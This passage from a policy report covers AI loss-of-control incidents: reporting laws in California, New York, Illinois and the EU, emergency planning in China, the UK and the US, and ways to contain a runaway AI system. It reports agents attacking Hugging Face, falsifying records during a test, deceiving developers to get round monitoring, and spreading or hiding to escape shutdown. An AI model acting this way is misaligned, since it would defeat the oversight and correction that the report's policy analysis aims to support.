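  • loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury

  • a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

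The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's agents caused a reportable incident when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth kind might apply, because METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their records during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A loss of control that injures one person must therefore be reported, but a much larger one that injures nobody may not have to be, even though the state might learn more from it about what could happen next.

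New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both take effect on 1 January 2027, with almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. They give developers much less time to report than California does, 72 hours in both states according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Such an audit could reveal that nobody follows the written plan, but it is not a drill, and a developer could pass it with a plan that would fail in practice.

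Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These duties are binding, but the Code of Practice, which companies can use to show compliance, is voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that a company that doesn't sign the code has to demonstrate equivalent compliance by other means.

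The Code requires developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. Authorities could use those estimates to prepare. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The second category fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything on California's list. However, most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so lawyers could dispute whether the reporting duty covers it.

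| Law | Who has the main duties | When they begin | What developers must assess or plan | Deadline for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that use over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | A published framework; regular summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | 1 January 2027 | A published framework | 72 hours |
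| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | A published framework; summaries of internal-use risk; a yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, with its Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risk; under the Code, a framework with risk tiers | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

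Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 1 January 2028 as the starting date for the duty to publish a framework in Illinois, which is later than the table suggests. Illinois will accept compliance with federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Congress could also override all three state laws. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a president could generally do so alone, despite an executive order of December 2025.

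### What applies to an ordinary deployer

MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, stresses that California's law applies to developers, not to the businesses that use their tools. A hospital, bank or utility that buys access to a model has no duties under the law.

The EU AI Act's rules for deployers mostly cover uses that it classes as high-risk. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it appears dangerous and tell the provider about serious incidents. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

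The Act's high-risk list includes banks' credit-scoring systems and AI that serves as a safety component in an electricity or water network. An agent that orders medicines probably isn't on it. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but an ordering agent doesn't do that, and it is unlikely to count as a medical device. A hospital group could therefore run such an agent for years without any duty under the Act to test whether staff can stop it.

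Older rules matter more to such organisations because they apply whatever caused the failure:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Medicare rule on emergency preparedness | Hospitals in the Medicare programme | A plan for all hazards that includes medicine supplies, with two exercises a year |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Emergency services, councils and hospitals with emergency departments, among others | Risk assessments and plans to keep working in an emergency |
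| EU NIS2 Directive | Most medium and large organisations in health, energy, water and other essential sectors | Continuity and crisis plans; a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Tested continuity plans; a way to leave critical technology suppliers; a first report within 24 hours of learning of a major incident |
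| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Automatic limits that block orders before they reach the market |

The SEC charged Knight Capital under the last of these rules. The rule required the firm to have working limits whether a person, an old program or an AI agent sent the orders.

NIS2's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. An event that compromises the availability of a service is enough, so a sub-agent emptying a hospital's shelves could qualify if the disruption is severe. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so a hospital has to check the national version.

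None of these rules requires an organisation to consider an AI agent that keeps acting after a stop order. A hospital could satisfy an inspector with plans for only a flood and a power cut. But the duties are broad enough for the hospital group to add the agent to its existing risk assessment, and a US hospital could probably count the half-day drill as one of its two yearly exercises. This would cost less than a separate AI programme, and managers already have to make time for the exercises.

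#### Who tells the developer?

Suppose a patient in California is injured because the group's sub-agent kept moving medicines. If the agent runs on a covered model, that could be a loss of control that the developer must report. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't require the hospital to tell anyone. The hospital may also have bought the agent from a software company that rents the model from someone else. If each company waits a month to inform the next, the state will hear about the injury months later, even though no one has broken California's law.

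The group can prevent this with a contract. It could promise to tell its supplier within a day about any injury linked to the agent, and require the supplier to tell the model's developer just as quickly. The group can also report directly to the state, since California must accept reports from the public. The emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

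### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

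An external auditor could still be valuable, particularly before the Illinois audits begin. But a company can leave or reinterpret the accord when it becomes inconvenient, which is also when the public would most need it.

California's law deals with this problem in part. A large developer chooses much of what goes into its framework, but must then comply with it. The developer can still weaken its commitments, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A deployer that relies on a supplier's safety promises should therefore find out which of them appear in the published framework and put the others into its contract with the supplier.

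### China's emergency system

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to Zhang and colleagues, the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention (including preparation), monitoring for early signs of trouble, rescue and other response work, and rebuilding.

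In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. They define four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The ten categories come from an existing standard, so staff may find it hard to classify an incident in which an agent misuses its legitimate access. The guidelines are not binding, and according to Zhang and colleagues, China's binding rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes.

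Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular precautions if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The developer would announce its tests and thresholds in the prevention phase, then run those tests at set intervals in the monitoring phase and use the results as a warning system. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works like this, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

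The proposal fits China's system well in theory, but it covers only the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues liken their focus to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Someone still has to decide who may disconnect a data centre, which services need to keep running and when it is safe to reconnect. China's experience with floods and epidemics could help with moving supplies and people, but it offers less guidance on finding every running copy of a model.

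### The UK's risk registers

The UK distinguishes between acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 risks, including the effects of AI. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published in July, still treats AI as a chronic risk. It adds three acute risks. One, called "digital resilience failure", is based on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the other two are about disruption to data infrastructure.

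This classification fits the slow kind of loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI until they can no longer manage without it, but it fits a runaway agent badly. The break-in at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to spread, so it was acute by the government's definition. Departments have to show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, which gives them a reason to consider AI when they plan for a cyberattack or a power cut. But nobody has to write a reasonable worst case for loss of control unless it is classified as an acute risk in its own right.

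The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) stated in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer from February, that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. Kanishka Narayan (2026), another member of the government, was asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios. In his reply of 5 March, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, he described research by the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for alignment projects, but did not name a coordinating mechanism. One may exist out of public view, but research into why models misbehave does not settle who would coordinate the departments.

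That question matters because in the UK the department that normally handles a subject also leads the response to related emergencies. An agent that disrupted hospitals, banks and the power grid would involve at least three departments besides the science ministry. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, describes the government's arrangements for emergencies that affect the whole system, including plans for independent panels to review its preparedness. Its paragraph on AI as a longer-term challenge mentions jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes, but not loss of control.

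The government is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act and could use the review to assign responsibility. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed an AI preparedness framework modelled on the country's approach to biological security. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the framework's aims include giving officials access to developers' information about threats so that they can build realistic scenarios.

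The UK maintains stockpiles and response teams under its "all hazards" approach. These would help during a power cut caused by either an AI agent or a storm, but they wouldn't help anyone stop the agent.

### The US and its channel to China

The US has no general federal AI law and seems to have no published federal plan specifically for loss of control. The existing preparations come from cybersecurity. CISA has run exercises with companies and written a guide to voluntary information sharing, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's standard playbooks for cyber incidents. Gruetzemacher notes that the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, but the public can't tell whether its plans would still work if infrastructure were lost across the country.

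The first officials to receive a formal report may work for a state. California and Illinois both chose their emergency-management agencies to receive reports. This makes sense because those agencies already operate around the clock and know the local hospitals and utilities. But they can't order a shutdown in other states, and they would need to know which federal officials to call.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, the US announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November, so the channel has no track record yet.

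Such a channel could help with the problem that stopped the players in RAND's games, who couldn't tell whether they faced a Chinese attack or an AI system that nobody controlled. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American networks, Beijing could say that it hadn't ordered the break-in, share technical details and help shut the agents down. A similar call from OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face if it had come a week earlier.

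A government that had ordered an attack could also claim to have lost control of the AI agents responsible, so the message needs evidence that the other side can check, such as the agents' credentials or a visible shutdown of the computers running them. Each country may hesitate to share this evidence because it would also reveal weaknesses. The channel between the governments will also work only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments would do well to agree beforehand on a few events that require a call, and to test the line at night.

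### Containment beyond one organisation

If an AI system is running in many places, no single company can contain it. Gruetzemacher suggests targeting the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. He lists these roughly in order of how much losing them would harm people, and sorts the possible measures into three classes.

| Class | Reach | Measures against a system that resists | Measures for an accident |
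|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic shutdown switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Computing and networks in a region or country | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting or dividing networks | Emergency shutdowns ordered by a regulator, limits on computing |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, possibly in many countries | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns and separation of infrastructure across borders |

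Class 0 is the only class that an ordinary organisation can carry out alone. The step to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Authorities may never face the easier case of two or three sites.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Class 1 measures could work then, but disconnecting cloud regions will do much less if the system later hides on home computers and phones. A partial network shutdown would slow a large group of simpler agents that copy themselves, but it would not remove them all because there are so many.

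A government can't switch off a data centre in another country without that country's help, short of attacking it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that major incidents will require either cooperation or a violation of another state's sovereignty, and that his framework leaves the matter largely open. Domestic authority can also be uncertain. A 1934 US law allows the president to close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it predates the internet and was not written for runaway software.

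#### The harm from shutting things down

Class 1 measures would interrupt payments, deliveries and hospital records. Gruetzemacher warns that disruptions lasting days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend heavily on digital systems. The hospital group, for example, plans to fall back on ordering by telephone, but many telephone systems now run over the internet. If the government cut the network to contain an agent elsewhere, the group would lose its own agent and might also be unable to order by telephone.

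Class 2 would be far worse. He expects the loss of power to affect medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people. Smaller power failures support the general concern. Texas health officials counted 246 deaths linked to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity, and attributed most of them to the cold. The storm itself caused some of those deaths, but the power failure was also temporary and in one state, and the rest of the country could help.

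A long shutdown could also hamper the search for the system. Investigators need electricity and communications, and a program hidden on a switched-off device may start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher considers leaving some networks disconnected or replacing the affected equipment, which would be safe but enormously expensive. He also discusses RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's idea of building an AI system to hunt down the rogue one. That system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so it could also get out of control.

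#### How much evidence is enough?

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in Gruetzemacher's demand for very strong verification before a Class 2 shutdown. Suppose a shutdown costs C, the threat would cause a loss of L if it is real, and the shutdown has a chance e of preventing that loss. On average, acting is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real, p, satisfies

p > C / (e × L)

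Stix and colleagues' estimate of $2.26 trillion for blackouts in the US and EU can stand in for the cost of a shutdown. The 50% chance that the shutdown works is an invented figure.

| Loss if the threat is real | Probability needed | Probability needed if the shutdown cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| $14.4 trillion (several biological weapons) | 31% | 16% |
| $543.5 trillion (human extinction) | 0.8% | 0.4% |

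The second row seems to contradict Gruetzemacher, since it would justify a blackout on a probability of under 1%, but there are good reasons not to follow it. No method can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.8% from one of 0.08% during a crisis. Even if the estimates were accurate, a government that always acted at 0.8% would cut the power about 125 times for each real threat, and people would stop complying long before that. The estimated cost of a blackout also leaves out many of the deaths it would cause. An adversarial system or a hostile state might also fake the warning signs to make a country disable itself.

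Waiting for near certainty is also dangerous, because proof may arrive only after containment has become impossible. Officials could reduce this dilemma by using limited measures to gather evidence. For example, they could disconnect one cloud region for an hour and see whether the suspicious activity stops, moves or resumes from elsewhere. If it moves at once to computers that nobody knew about, the case for wider action becomes much stronger. The region would lose service during the test, which is serious but recoverable if its hospitals and banks can manage for an hour.

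### Services that can survive a shutdown

The last column of the table contains the main argument for resilience. If essential services are prepared well enough to halve the harm from a shutdown, leaders can justify one at half the probability, so they can act earlier. The same preparations reduce the harm if the alarm is false.

Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and power. He calls this kind of resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development, and it should appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, doubt the catastrophic scenarios but also favour resilience. However, Gruetzemacher admits that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Reserves cost money every year and have no visible benefit until an emergency, so resilience may be achievable only in the sense that few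 people would object to it in principle.

He also wants to make it possible to recover from some losses of control that would otherwise be permanent. For example, large power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that no software can override, and could require two people to be present for a restart. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive an authorisation code from a system under human control. These measures rely on physical limits rather than on outwitting the AI system. They would need detailed engineering, because a code that every robot needs is a single point of failure that an attacker could use to stop them all.

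Gruetzemacher argues that strong resilience might deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would be less certain of success. This is the most speculative part of his case. It assumes that the system plans ahead, weighs its chances and knows what people have prepared, and it doesn't apply to accidents. The other benefits of resilience don't depend on this argument.

To prepare for a government shutdown, the hospital group needs to work out how it would get medicines without its agent or a telephone. It could arrange with its main supplier that if they lose contact for 24 hours, the supplier will deliver an agreed set of urgent medicines to each hospital by road. Each pharmacy would keep a printed list of these medicines and update it every month. This would work equally well after a storm or a cyberattack, and the group can test it by having one hospital stop contacting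 the supplier for a day.
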